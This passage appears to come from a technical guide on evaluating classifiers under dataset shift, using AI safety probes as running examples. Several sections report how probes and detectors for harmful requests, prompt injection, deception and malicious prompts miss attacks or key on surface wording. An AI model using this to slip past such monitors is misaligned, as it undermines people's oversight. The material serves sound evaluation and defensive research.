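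If 10,000 sentences from the new dataset include 500 arguments, half of them on topic, the classifier flags 79 arguments and 760 non-arguments at a threshold of 3. About 754 of the 760 false positives (99%) are on topic. The classifier finds 77 of the 250 on-topic arguments but only one or two of the 250 off-topic ones. Raising the threshold from 1.25 to 3 lowers recall from 89% to 31% for on-topic arguments and from 23% to 0.6% for off-topic ones, so the classifier behaves more like a topic detector.

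The flat curve shows that the ranking is poor but not why. A weak classifier that ignored topic could produce almost the same curve. If arguments scored 0.34 points higher than other sentences on average, with the same noise and no effect of topic, the AUROC would also be 0.60, and precision at a recall of 16% would also be 0.09. But only half of this classifier's false positives would be on topic, and its recall would be the same for both topics. Builders therefore have to split the errors by topic to tell whether topic caused the loss.

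A precision-recall curve can also rise with recall, which happens when the highest scores go mostly to negatives. *Predicting and Validating Protein Interactions Using Network Structure* calls this "perverse retrieval". The score model produces such a curve if the correlation reverses, so that 5% of arguments and 95% of other sentences are on topic. Precision then rises from 0.007 at a threshold of 3 to 0.018 at 1.25 and 0.038 at 0, staying below the chance level of 0.05 throughout.

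### Separating threshold, prevalence and ranking

When a classifier does worse on a new dataset, builders can use a labelled sample from it to find out how much of the loss comes from the threshold, the prevalence and the ranking:

1. Apply the source threshold to the new sentences and record recall, the false-positive rate and precision.
2. Put the measured recall and false-positive rate into the precision formula with the source prevalence. The result is the precision the classifier would have if positives were as common as in the source dataset.
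3. Choose a new threshold that restores the recall measured on the source dataset. To avoid flattering the result, choose it on one half of the new sentences and use the other half for the last step.
4. Compute precision at the new threshold, again with the source prevalence. If it is lower than on the source dataset, the ranking has become worse.

The next table applies this to the score model, with a source prevalence of 50% and a source threshold of 1.25. Each new dataset differs from the source dataset in one way, except in the last row.

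| Change in the new dataset | Recall at 1.25 | Precision at 1.25 | Same, corrected to 50% prevalence | Precision at 86% recall and 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| prevalence is 5% | 86% | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| every score is 1 lower | 57% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| topic is independent of label | 56% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| all three | 32% | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

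Lower scores and an uninformative topic cue reduce recall by almost the same amount, so the cause has to be identified from precision. If every score drops by 1, most sentences still above the threshold are arguments, and moving the threshold to 0.25 restores the original performance. If topic is no longer informative, no threshold gives a precision of 0.86 at a recall of 0.86. In the last row, correcting for prevalence raises precision from 0.08 to 0.61 but does not undo the loss in ranking quality.

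Setting the threshold to restore a fixed recall is better here than setting it to maximize F1. At a prevalence of 50%, flagging every sentence gives an F1 of 0.67, about the best this classifier can reach on the new mix at any threshold. It also helps to compare precision at several levels of recall, because two rankings can have the same precision at one level but differ at others.

The procedure treats the new labels as correct. If the new annotators defined an argument differently, the difference appears as a ranking loss in the last step, and only relabelling can distinguish this from a real ranking loss.

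### A wrong offset or a wrong direction

A linear probe scores an activation vector *x* as *w · x + b*. The weights *w* define a direction in activation space and determine the order of the scores, while the offset *b* shifts all the scores equally. Either the weights or the offset can be wrong on a new dataset, and studies of probes that test whether a statement is true show the difference between these two errors.

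Early probes of this kind learned from affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activations for a statement as

μ + τ·t_G + τ·π·t_P

where μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Along the general direction t_G, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, the two sides swap for negated statements, so the AUROC is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

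A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish the two directions, so it learns a mixture of them. If the directions are perpendicular and equally strong and the probe weights them equally, their contributions add for affirmative statements and cancel for negated ones. The probe then cannot separate true negated statements from false ones at all, whatever its offset.

Bürger and colleagues trained a new probe on both kinds of statement, learning the direction first and then the offset. They tested it on datasets left out of training and found two kinds of failure. The probe misclassified about 200 of 1,496 statements about which country a city is in, all of them false statements that it called true. The AUROC on this dataset was 1.0, so a different offset would have corrected every error. On statements about where inventors lived, the direction itself did not separate true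 from false well.

The probe also classified replies that a language model gave in role-play, for instance as an estate agent selling a house with termites. It was correct on 94% of 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, with an AUROC of about 1. It made roughly eight errors, six to eight of them on lies. An ordinary logistic regression was 79% accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.86 and about 22 errors, 16 of them on lies. Both probes made most of their errors on lies, so lopsided errors alone do not show that the ranking is intact, and builders also have to check the AUROC.

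The researchers suspect that logistic regression found a worse direction because it learns the direction and the offset together. The role-play data provide limited evidence for this. One researcher sorted the replies by hand and found that the model mostly lied in scenarios that gave it a reason to, so a probe could do well by detecting the incentive. The new probe classified honest replies correctly 82% of the time when there was an incentive to lie, but there were only six such replies.

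### Prompts that only sound harmful

Tsatsos trained his probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts contain alarming words by design. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. He divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type together with its unsafe counterpart, and tested the probes on each group after training on the other seven. The AUROC averaged 0.88 to 0.93 across four base models. The best text-only baseline, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.73. A baseline that used single words reached 0.68, and prompt length alone was no better than guessing.

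He then trained each probe on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested it on OR-Bench, a benchmark with different authors. The test set had 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process judged safe.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on XSTest | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| AUROC on OR-Bench | 0.747 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.840 |
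| Toxic prompts flagged at threshold 0 | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts flagged at threshold 0 | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |
| Toxic prompts flagged at the threshold with 90% recall on XSTest | 19% | 22% | 22% | 34% |

The ranking got worse for every model. The text-only baseline also fell, to 0.64, but the probes fell by more, so their advantage shrank from 0.15–0.20 to 0.03–0.20. For the Llama model, the error bars of the probe and the baseline overlap. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The results fit this conclusion, but OR-Bench's labels come from its moderation process, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

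Moving the threshold would not fix these probes. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, an assumption that fits the reported rates fairly well, a probe with an AUROC of 0.84 that catches 90% of the toxic prompts would also flag about 45% of the harmless but alarming ones. At the same catch rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 would flag about 75% of them.

The threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts catches only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because the OR-Bench prompts get lower scores. Some of this drop may come from overfitting. Tsatsos trained these probes on every XSTest prompt, so he appears to have set the threshold on training prompts. A probe with thousands of weights can give 450 training prompts much more extreme scores than it gives new prompts of the same kind. The threshold must be above 0, since it catches far fewer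 toxic prompts than a threshold of 0 does. Setting it on held-out XSTest prompts would probably have given a lower threshold and a smaller drop.

Precision also depends heavily on which harmless prompts the probe is given, because a false-positive rate measured on one mix of prompts may not hold for another. The probes flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. Suppose that 1% of requests are toxic and the Qwen2.5-Math probe catches 67% of them. If all the other requests are ordinary and it flags 3% of them, its precision is 18%. If they all sound alarming and it flags 29%, its precision is 2%.

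Reusing a probe on another model can shift the scores without damaging their order. Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to versions of the base models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a stronger model. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming but were flagged at threshold 0 rose to between 38% and 68%. An auditor who checked AUROC alone would miss this increase, because AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.042.

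### Miscalibration under shift

Some builders set the threshold by its false-positive rate instead of its recall, since harmless examples are easier to collect than harmful ones. Recall can still vary widely between datasets. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set a threshold for each of three prompt-injection detectors so that it flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept that threshold for other datasets. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The same caution applies to deception probes, such as those in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), because a false-positive rate measured on one kind of harmless text may not hold for another.

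A classifier's predicted probabilities can be wrong too. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the sentences to which it gives a 70% probability are positive. In the score model at 5% prevalence, a sentence that scores exactly 3 has a 52% chance of being an argument in the source mix but a 7% chance in the new mix. Correcting for prevalence cannot help, because the prevalence is the same in both mixes.

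The usual summary, expected calibration error, can miss such failures when positives are rare. It groups examples by predicted probability and averages the gap between each group's mean prediction and its actual share of positives, weighting each gap by group size. On a dataset of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, a detector that Biswas tested had a calibration error of only 0.06, even though its average prediction for the attacks was about 0.91 too low. A detector that gave every document a probability of 0 would have a calibration error of 0.07 on this dataset, so 0.06 is no evidence that the detector works.

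The figure of 0.91 reflects the detector's failure to recognise the attacks, which recall measures more directly. It is not strictly a measure of calibration, because a detector that gave every document in the dataset a probability of 7% would be perfectly calibrated, yet its predictions for the attacks would be 0.93 too low.

### The dispute over the area under the curve

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision over all levels of recall. Many researchers prefer it to AUROC when positives are rare. Their reasons usually come from two papers, one by Davis and Goadrich and the other by Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*.

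AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. When negatives greatly outnumber positives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false-positive rate, so two classifiers can look similar on a ROC plot and very different on a precision-recall plot. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that readers of ROC plots on such data tend to misjudge how reliable the classifier's positive decisions are, and that precision directly estimates the share of those decisions that will be correct.

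Davis and Goadrich proved that the ROC and precision-recall plots contain the same information for a given dataset, except where recall is zero. If one classifier's curve is never below another's on one plot, the same is true on the other. The classifier with the larger area can differ between the plots only if the curves cross. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one classifier ranks over half of the positives very high and has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of only 0.038.

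The main case against preferring AUPRC comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen positive. They show that

AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) · E[ FPR(t) / P(score > t) ]

where E is the average over the positives and P(score > t) is the share of all sentences that score above *t*. Dividing by this share gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where few sentences score higher.

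For example, suppose a classifier ranks ten sentences, and only the second and tenth are positive. Swapping either the first two sentences or the last two puts one more pair in the right order, which raises the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50. Average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, rises from 0.35 to 0.60 when the first two are swapped, but only to 0.36 when the last two are.

McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on which errors matter, regardless of prevalence. AUPRC suits searches where false positives are expensive and only the top of the list matters, such as choosing molecules for costly experiments. In screening for a serious disease, the errors that matter most are missed cases, which are positives with low scores, and AUPRC gives these little weight. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*,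 guidance from 2024, also warns against confusing class imbalance with the consequences of errors. It adds that AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC on imbalanced data because the two measure different things, not because AUROC overestimates performance.

Another objection to AUPRC is that it can favour groups with higher prevalence. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated for one of two groups, and positives in that group become rare enough, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only the other group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives and, in one version, made the ranking within the other group worse. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and larger where they differed more. For an argument classifier,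 the groups could be topics, and choosing between classifiers by AUPRC may favour the one that best ranks sentences on the topic where arguments are most common, even if it does badly on the others.

McDermott and colleagues also used a language model to help search over 1.5 million papers, and found 424 that call AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite no source, and 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. They most often misattribute the claim to Davis and Goadrich, who recommend looking at the precision-recall curve but do not say that its area is the better measure.

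Recent papers still disagree about which area to use. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to support preferring AUPRC, and suggests that abundant negatives can dominate the AUROC. Their number alone cannot cause this, because every pair in the AUROC contains one positive and one negative. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas because neither directly measures its goal, which is to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false positives among the flagged cases below a limit.

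AUROC is safer than AUPRC for comparing performance across datasets because it does not change with prevalence alone. In the score model with the source mix, AUROC is 0.93 at both 50% and 5% prevalence, while AUPRC falls from about 0.92 to about 0.49. Builders who want to compare precision-recall curves from two datasets should first recalculate precision at a common prevalence. To decide whether a classifier is good enough to use, they need its precision and recall at the intended threshold and expected prevalence, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC provides.

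### Few sentences above a high threshold

The left end of a precision-recall curve, where the threshold is high, is the least certain part. Suppose the builders label 1,000 random sentences at 5% prevalence with the source mix. At a threshold of 3, the classifier flags about 24 sentences, 15 of which are arguments. Precision is 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.43 to 0.79. At a threshold of 4, it flags about four sentences. If three are arguments, precision rises to 0.75, but the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.95, so the rise could easily be chance.

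To estimate a precision near 0.63 to within 5 points, the builders need about 360 flagged sentences. At a threshold of 3, the classifier flags 2.3% of all sentences, so they would have to label more than 15,000 randomly chosen sentences to get that many. They can label far fewer by running the classifier on unlabelled text and labelling only a random sample of what it flags. This gives precision but not recall, which also requires an estimate of how many positives score below the threshold. For that, the builders can label samples from several score ranges and weight each range by the number of sentences in it.

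Choosing the threshold with the highest measured precision makes the problem worse, because the highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. For this reason, Davis and Goadrich recommend choosing thresholds on separate data.

The uncertainty also affects which area measure is better for choosing between similar classifiers. *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) compared how much each measure varies by chance with how much it improves when a classifier gets better. In simulations, AUROC was usually better at telling classifiers apart, but AUPRC was better when the classifiers were already strong and positives were rare. The simulations mostly modeled improvement by adding a fixed amount to the scores of positives, and real improvements may be less uniform. Beam also notes that a precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate when the sample is small and positives are rare.

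### Positives missing from the labels

When positives are rare, annotators may overlook some of them, or dataset builders may treat every unlabelled sentence as negative. If a classifier flags one of these missed positives, it is counted as a false positive. If the annotators miss a random 20% of the arguments, measured precision is 80% of true precision. In 10,000 sentences with the source mix and a threshold of 3, the classifier flags 147 arguments and 88 other sentences, but only about 117 of these 235 sentences are labelled as arguments. Measured precision is therefore 0.50 instead of 0.63. Measured recall stays at about 29%, because the missed arguments are left out of both the count of flagged arguments and the total.

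The AUROC falls by less than 0.01 in this example, because the 100 missed arguments make up only 1% of the sentences labelled negative. A classifier with a good AUROC but surprisingly low precision at high thresholds may therefore be finding arguments that the annotators missed. Relabelling a sample of the flagged sentences blind can check this.

Missing positive labels do more harm when they are concentrated in particular topics. Suppose the builders of the new dataset found its arguments by searching for words about nuclear power and labelled everything else negative. All 250 arguments on other topics would then be labelled negative. At a threshold of 3, measured recall would be 31% instead of the true 16%, because it would leave out the arguments that the classifier almost always misses. Precision would stay at 0.09. Splitting recall by topic would not reveal the problem either, because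 the dataset would have no labelled positives on other topics.

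## Tests that separate the target property from surface features

Builders can split errors by topic only if the dataset contains every combination of topic and label. When it doesn't, or when the split leaves the cause of the errors unclear, they can change what the classifier receives by removing part of the input, keeping a whole topic out of training, editing a sentence so that its label changes, or rewording it without changing its label.

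### Text-only and partial-input baselines

A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier trained on only part of each example and tested on the same part of other examples. That part should not be enough to determine the label. If the label depends on the whole input, the baseline should do little better than always giving the most common label.

The best-known case comes from natural language inference. Crowd workers read a sentence, called the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one that must be true given the premise, one that might be true and one that cannot be true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of the test examples in SNLI, one of the two main datasets, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On the two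 test sets of MultiNLI, the other main dataset, it scored 54% and 52%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

Even the length of a hypothesis was a clue to its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were of the "might be true" kind, probably because crowd workers often wrote them by inventing a purpose or a cause. Hypotheses written by language models also contain such clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on these too, and that they transfer better between datasets written by language models than to SNLI, so the language models may write in similar ways.

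A strong baseline shows that a classifier could do well by using cues. To see whether existing models did so, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the baseline got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The same division works for the 100 held-out sentences from the debate site. A rule that calls every sentence about nuclear power an argument is right on 84 of them and wrong on the other 16, which are 10 arguments on other topics and 6 plain statements about nuclear power. A classifier that only follows topic is also 84% accurate, getting all the easy sentences right and all the hard ones wrong. One that detects arguments, with errors unrelated to topic, might reach the same overall accuracy by getting 71 of the easy sentences and 13 of the hard ones right.

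The best of the three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested was right on 93% of the easy SNLI examples and 73% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, but a model that used only those cues would have scored close to zero on the hard examples. The 20-point gap may reflect some reliance on cues, or the hard examples may be harder for other reasons, such as more debatable labels.

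Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models use the premise. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a word-count model got right, and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. This is false under the original premise, where she is in a green field, but true under the edited one, where she is on an ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times and get the edited example wrong.

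A fine-tuned RoBERTa model correctly classified 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples and about 75% of 300 from a related task. A word-count model given the full input got 16% and 24% right. So RoBERTa used the premise, though not reliably. When the edit changed a hypothesis from possibly true to necessarily true, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

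A weak baseline does not prove that a dataset is free of cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together reveal the label, but neither does so alone. A baseline given only one of the sentences can do no better than chance, while a model given both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence. Real datasets contain weaker cues of this kind. On SNLI, adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although a person would find that noun almost useless.

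A partial-input baseline for a single-sentence classifier can use the topic words alone, or the words without their order. For an activation probe, the baseline usually uses the text without the activations. On XSTest, which puts alarming words in both classes by design, Tsatsos's probes clearly beat a text-only baseline. If a benchmark's classes differ in vocabulary, the probe and the baseline may both be near perfect, which makes the comparison uninformative.

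### Masking words and holding out topics

Masking tests whether a trained classifier depends on topic words. The builders replace those words in the test sentences with a neutral symbol and score the sentences again. If the classifier depends on the words, its scores should change a lot, as they did when Kumar and colleagues masked geographical words in Reddit posts. Feger and colleagues removed the function words instead.

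The builders should look at the order of the scores as well as the decisions. In the four-sentence example from the first section, after "reactors", "carbon", "plant" and "cooling" are masked, both arguments score −0.5 and both plain statements score −2.0. Recall at a threshold of 0 falls from 50% to zero, but the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1 because the misleading topic words are gone.

Masking topic words leaves a sentence unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so performance may fall simply because the sentence is incomplete. Masking the same number of random words of similar frequency gives a rough estimate of that effect. A small drop does not show that the classifier ignores topic, since the remaining words may also reveal it, as "fuel rods" does when "reactors" is masked.

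Researchers can hold out a topic without using artificial text. They train on some topics, test on another, and compare the result with a test in which the training and test data cover the same topics. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, made this comparison with 25,492 arguments on eight topics, including nuclear energy and gun control. They trained linear probes on the activations of seven pretrained language models and on GloVe, an older set of word vectors. The probes had to predict an argument's stance (for, against or neutral) and three properties of its words: part of speech, grammatical links between words, and whether a phrase names a person, place or organisation.

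On unseen topics, macro F1 was on average 11 points lower for stance, 4.5 points lower for names, and lower by about one point or less for the two grammatical tasks. This pattern would be expected if topic vocabulary affected the scores, since names depend on topic much more than grammar does. When topics were held out, 49% of the names in the test data had not occurred in training, compared with 35% otherwise, and probes did worse on new names in both setups.

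The ranking of the models also changed. Probes on BART had the best stance score on familiar topics, 60.8, but fell to 44.4 on unseen ones, behind ALBERT and DeBERTa. ELECTRA had one of the lowest scores on familiar topics, 46.6, and dropped only 3.5 points on unseen ones. A small drop therefore doesn't show that a classifier is good, because the score of a classifier that learned little from the topic won't fall much when the topic changes.

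Surface features may not account for all of the 11 points. Stance is relative to a topic. Praise for armed self-defence, for example, is an argument against gun control, but a probe that wasn't trained on that topic has no examples of which side such praise supports. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, Waldis and colleagues also removed information about topic-specific words from the activations. They measured how specific a word is by dividing its odds of occurring in one topic by its odds in the others, and found that language models differ considerably in how much they depend on such words.

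Holding out a topic can also be too easy a test if the training topics are related to it, as Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues suspected was the case in their study. For example, nuclear energy would be a better test for a classifier trained on sentences about school uniforms than for one trained on sentences about coal power.

### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

A *minimal pair* is two sentences that differ in the target property and as little else as possible. A classifier that detects the property should score the positive one higher, while one that relies on topic should give both about the same score. Builders can also make the opposite edit, changing the topic and keeping the argument. Together the two edits give four sentences, scored here with the weights from the first section and zero for any word not listed there:

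| | Argument | No argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | We should keep the reactors open, because they emit no carbon. (2.0) | We kept the reactors open, and they emit no carbon. (0.5) |
| Libraries | We should keep the libraries open, because they charge no fees. (−0.5) | We kept the libraries open, and they charge no fees. (−2.0) |

Turning the argument into a report lowers the score by 1.5 on either topic. Changing the topic from nuclear power to libraries lowers it by 2.5. The classifier orders both minimal pairs correctly, so it responds to something about arguments, but more strongly to topic.

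Even when the classifier orders a pair correctly, the argument might not be the cause, since the edit also removed "should" and "because", which have positive weights of their own. A second pair can separate these words from the reasoning. "Close the reactors, their licence has expired" gives a reason for doing something and scores −0.2. "The reactors closed because their licence expired" only explains an event and scores 0.7. The classifier gets this pair wrong, so it had learned to respond to the word "because" rather than to reasons for acting. One pair is only an illustration. With 100 independent pairs, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 10 points.

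The most influential test of this type is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three shortcuts in natural language inference:

- The premise implies any sentence made up of its own words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- The premise implies any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
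- The premise implies any complete clause or phrase in it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

These shortcuts usually work on MultiNLI. Only about a tenth of the relevant training examples contradict the first shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found that about half of those have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another shortcut.

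For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that could plausibly combine in any order, so that a model could not get the answer by ruling out implausible events, such as a book reading a student. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the models' training data.

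Four models, including BERT, were almost always right where the shortcut worked. Where it failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that had learned nothing about these sentences would have scored closer to 50%, so accuracy this far below chance suggests a specific wrong rule. BERT's accuracy varied by sentence type. It was 49% on cases where an "if" clause does not imply its content, and 0% on cases where the subject and object had swapped places.

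A model that gave a high score to every sentence pair with shared words would have the same accuracy failure even if it ranked true implications slightly above false ones. Comparing the scores of matched true and false implications would show whether it does.

HANS sentences come from templates and look artificial. A *contrast set*, a term from a 2020 paper by Gardner and colleagues, starts from real test examples instead. People who know the dataset make several small edits to one example, most of which change its label, and a classifier passes only if it labels the whole group correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises have a similar design.

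Small edits still have side effects, which researchers sometimes cannot avoid. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect whether an earlier step in an arithmetic problem contained a wrong answer. Each of 500 problems had a correct version and versions that differed in the wrong answer and whatever followed from it. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.98, but the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the wrong answers also differ from the right ones in digits, units, size and length.

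Goel and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. One held out whole problems, and the other held out one of five types of error, such as multiplying the answer by ten. Detection still worked in both, so the probe probably wasn't relying on a clue specific to one type of error. They also point out that the AUROC was exactly 0.5 at the embedding layer when the probe read only the last token. This is weaker evidence, because both versions end with the same question, so their last tokens start out identical, and later layers can copy the digits from earlier in the text.

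The complement of a minimal pair is a test that changes one cue and leaves the target property alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses this test on models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a cue within the record of the agent's actions but keeps the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. Klein's edits of a person's gender in biographies worked the same way.

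### Rewording that preserves the meaning

A classifier that detects meaning should give similar scores to sentences that mean the same thing. "Nuclear stations release no CO2, so they ought to stay open" makes the same argument as the sentence about keeping the reactors open, but contains none of the words with a listed weight. It scores −2.0 instead of 2.0. This difference shows that the classifier depends on wording, but doesn't show which words matter. According to the listed weights, 2.5 of the 4 points lost came from topic words and 1.5 from "should" and "because".

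Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well the activations of ten language models separate true statements from false ones when the statements in four datasets are reworded. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements (and swapped the labels to match), translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged the clauses the way Yoda from *Star Wars* does.

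To measure how unfamiliar a statement had become, they used perplexity, which is low when the language model finds each token predictable from the ones before it. For a statement of N tokens *u*₁ to *u*_N, it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln P(*u*_i | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity measures unfamiliarity only indirectly. For one family of models with public training data, the researchers confirmed that perplexity closely tracked how often the statements' word sequences occurred in that data.

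On the simplest dataset, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before any changes. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, whether the researchers used linear probes, used small neural networks, or asked the model if a statement was true. This happened on all four datasets, but at very different rates. AUROC fell most steeply for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, and barely fell for Gemma-3-4B. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly as on the full set.

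Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each reworded dataset, so they measured whether true and false statements were still separable, not whether an existing probe would still work. Negation hardly affected the AUROC of their retrained neural-network probes, although earlier probes trained on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones. When even a retrained probe does badly, as with heavy typos, the activations have lost the information or hold it in a form the probe cannot use.

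The researchers read the decline as a sign that the models' knowledge is tied to familiar phrasing. Some of the decline may instead come from errors in the altered statements, since a typo in a city's name can make a statement hard for anyone to judge, and a translation program can get a fact wrong. Translation lowered AUROC considerably without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as they measured it cannot fully explain the decline. They note that natural paraphrases would have been a better test but are hard to produce automatically without changing the meaning.

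### Do probes for malicious prompts detect malice?

Wang, Wei and colleagues applied several of these tests to probe classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations at the last token (*False Sense of Security*, preprint 2025; Findings of ACL, July 2026). They trained each probe on one harmless and one malicious dataset, holding out 20% of the prompts for testing. Across seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy on the held-out prompts was above 98%.

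They then tested the probes on three datasets left out of training: the harmless Dolly and the malicious HarmBench and AdvBench. Accuracy was 79% to 95% on Dolly, 0% to 31% on HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% on AdvBench. Because every prompt in HarmBench and AdvBench is malicious, accuracy on those datasets is recall at the chosen threshold. On Dolly, it is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The table gives some of the results as recall and false-positive rates. Every probe in the table was trained with Alpaca, a set of instructions, as its harmless data.

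| Model | Malicious training data | Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTailsEval | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The preprint gives no AUROC, precision-recall curve or other ranking measure. Low recall alone could mean that the malicious prompts still ranked above the harmless ones but scored below the threshold. Results at a single threshold only put bounds on the AUROC, which is the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the right order. If recall is *t* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the threshold separates at least *t*(1 − *f*) of the pairs in the right order and *f*(1 − *t*) in the wrong order. The AUROC therefore lies between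 *t*(1 − *f*) and 1 − *f*(1 − *t*). For the first probe in the table, with Dolly and AdvBench, that range is 0.36 to 0.92.

Comparing recall with the false-positive rate gives better evidence about the ranking. If higher scores always meant a greater chance of malice, recall would be at least as high as the false-positive rate at every threshold. It is lower in 14 of the 28 comparisons that the paper's figures allow, so in those cases the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the malicious ones. A few of these differences could be due to chance, but others are too large, such as the false-positive rate of 10.2% and recall of 0.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Lowering the threshold would not correct the ranking errors. If scores within each dataset were normally distributed with equal spread, even the best of the 28 comparisons would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.73.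 The ranking therefore failed, although displaced scores probably made the accuracy figures look worse.

One possible reason is the form of the prompts. The malicious training sets are mostly questions, and Alpaca is mostly commands. AdvBench also consists of commands, while Dolly contains many questions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would therefore do well on its own datasets, miss AdvBench and flag part of Dolly. Wang and colleagues found that probes on the first layer already reached 94% to 98% accuracy on their own datasets. At that layer, the activation at the last token still mostly reflects that token, so the final punctuation mark may have been a strong clue. They do not report testing this explanation, but rewriting AdvBench as questions would be a simple way to do so.

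Wang and colleagues followed the transfer test with a text-only baseline. Naive Bayes classifiers using single words, pairs or triples of words were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, and mostly above 95%. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes may rely on similar patterns. The high accuracy shows that the datasets are easy to separate by their words, but the probes could still have used something else. Testing naive Bayes on HarmBench and AdvBench would have been more useful, especially if it had missed the same prompts as the probes.

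The next test used a kind of minimal pair. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each malicious prompt with innocent ones and kept the grammar, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. A probe that detects harm should flag the original but not the rewrite. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites.

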